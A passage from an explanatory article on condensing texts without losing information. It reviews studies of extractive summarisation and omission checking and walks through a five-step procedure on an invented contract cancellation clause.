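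The guarantee also limits how much the method can cut. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.8, the best scoring model let the program remove 37% of the sentences in earnings calls, although only about 10% were important. For conversations between doctors and patients, where 81% of the sentences counted as important, the best result was 22% removed.

Copied sentences can be wordy, so Kuwahara and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to shorten them without losing any information. The proof doesn't cover this rewriting. They tested the method on earnings calls, aiming for success on 80% of documents. When they asked GPT-4o mini directly for a summary that kept a stated share of the important information, it succeeded on only 55% to 70%. Extracting sentences before rewriting them did much better at the same length, though not as well as extraction alone.

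### When a copied sentence misleads

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examines how often copied sentences mislead readers. People checked 1,600 summaries that 16 programs had made by copying sentences or parts of sentences from news articles, and found at least one problem in 30% of the summaries.

Most of the problems would confuse readers more than deceive them. In 15% of the summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had no clear reference, and in 11% a connecting word such as "but" appeared without the statement it connected to. In about 4%, a word referred to the wrong thing. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned to collect some of it. A program copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the army team but not the rubbish,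 so the team seemed to be going because most climbers fail.

These programs are old, but a newer model that copies single sentences can make the same mistake, because sentences depend on each other. Kuwahara and colleagues avoided part of this problem by joining each doctor's question to the patient's answer and scoring them as one unit. A rule and its exception in a contract need to be joined in the same way.

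### The procedure on a contract clause

These methods share a procedure that a person or a model can follow with any short text. Suppose someone asks for a 20-word version of this invented clause, which has 58 words:

> The Customer may cancel this Agreement at any time by giving written notice to the Supplier. Notice must reach the Supplier at least 30 days before the cancellation date. If the Supplier has raised its prices, however, 10 days is enough. The Customer must pay for all work completed before the date on which the cancellation takes effect.

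1. List the commitments, working only from the original and copying numbers and limiting words exactly. This clause has five, which appear in the table below.

2. Cut the text. A first attempt might be: "The Customer may cancel at any time by sending written notice 30 days in advance and paying for completed work."

3. Check each commitment separately, with a choice of "present", "changed" or "absent".

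| Commitment | In the 20-word version |
|---|---|
| The Customer may cancel at any time | present |
| Notice must be in writing | present |
| It must reach the Supplier at least 30 days before the cancellation date | changed: the Customer only has to send it by then |
| 10 days is enough if the Supplier has raised its prices | absent |
| The Customer must pay for all work completed before cancellation takes effect | changed: payment is now a condition of cancelling |

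4. Restore what is missing or wrong, then go through the whole list again: "The Customer may cancel at any time if written notice reaches the Supplier at least 30 days beforehand (10 if the Supplier has raised its prices), and must pay for all work completed before cancellation takes effect." The list can't reveal additions, so also check that the original supports everything in the new version.

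5. Report when the text can't meet the target. The restored version has 37 words, or 64% of the original. A few more could go, but reaching 20 would almost certainly mean dropping a commitment. The person who asked can accept the longer version or decide what to give up, which would make it a summary.

Copying the clause's first, second and last sentences would take 46 words and still omit the exception. A Customer facing a price rise would then believe the deadline was 30 days.

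### Which steps have evidence behind them

Listing and checking (steps 1 and 3) have the best support, from tests on clinical notes. Using a list and checking each fact separately, Fox and colleagues could tell the note with an omission from the complete one 79% of the time on a subset of the notes. The eight judges without a list did so at most 63% of the time on the full set. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to the list and the rest to judging each fact separately, so a model that writes a list but gives one overall verdict would lose most of the benefit.

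This kind of check matters most when a condensed text leaves out very little. Fu and colleagues found that the fewer lines they removed from a text, the harder it was for models to identify the missing ones.

Later steps won't catch anything the list misses. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in invented consultations. After three of the 30 lists were excluded for failing a check by other models, the rest included 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had recorded. The evidence doesn't show that the list must be made from the original alone, though that seems sensible because the shorter text could influence what goes on it. The single prompt that listed and checked facts with both texts in view caught more omissions than the system with separate steps, but it also raised more false alarms.

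There is less evidence that a list improves the cutting itself (step 2). The closest evidence is the earnings-call test, in which choosing the sentences first led to better summaries than asking for everything at once. Liu and colleagues also saw a small improvement when models listed the main claims before writing, but it could have been chance. Both tests involved summaries, so the benefit for condensation is still a guess.

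One round of repairs may not be enough to restore lost content (step 4). Fox and colleagues used their lists to repair 98 notes written by clinicians, and 17 still failed the strictest check afterwards.

Reporting a missed length target (step 5) is reasonable because the alternative is to drop a commitment without telling the reader, but none of these studies tested whether it helps. Trukhina and Vashkelis consider their method less suitable for fully replacing legal and medical texts, so anyone using the 37-word clause should keep the original contract.
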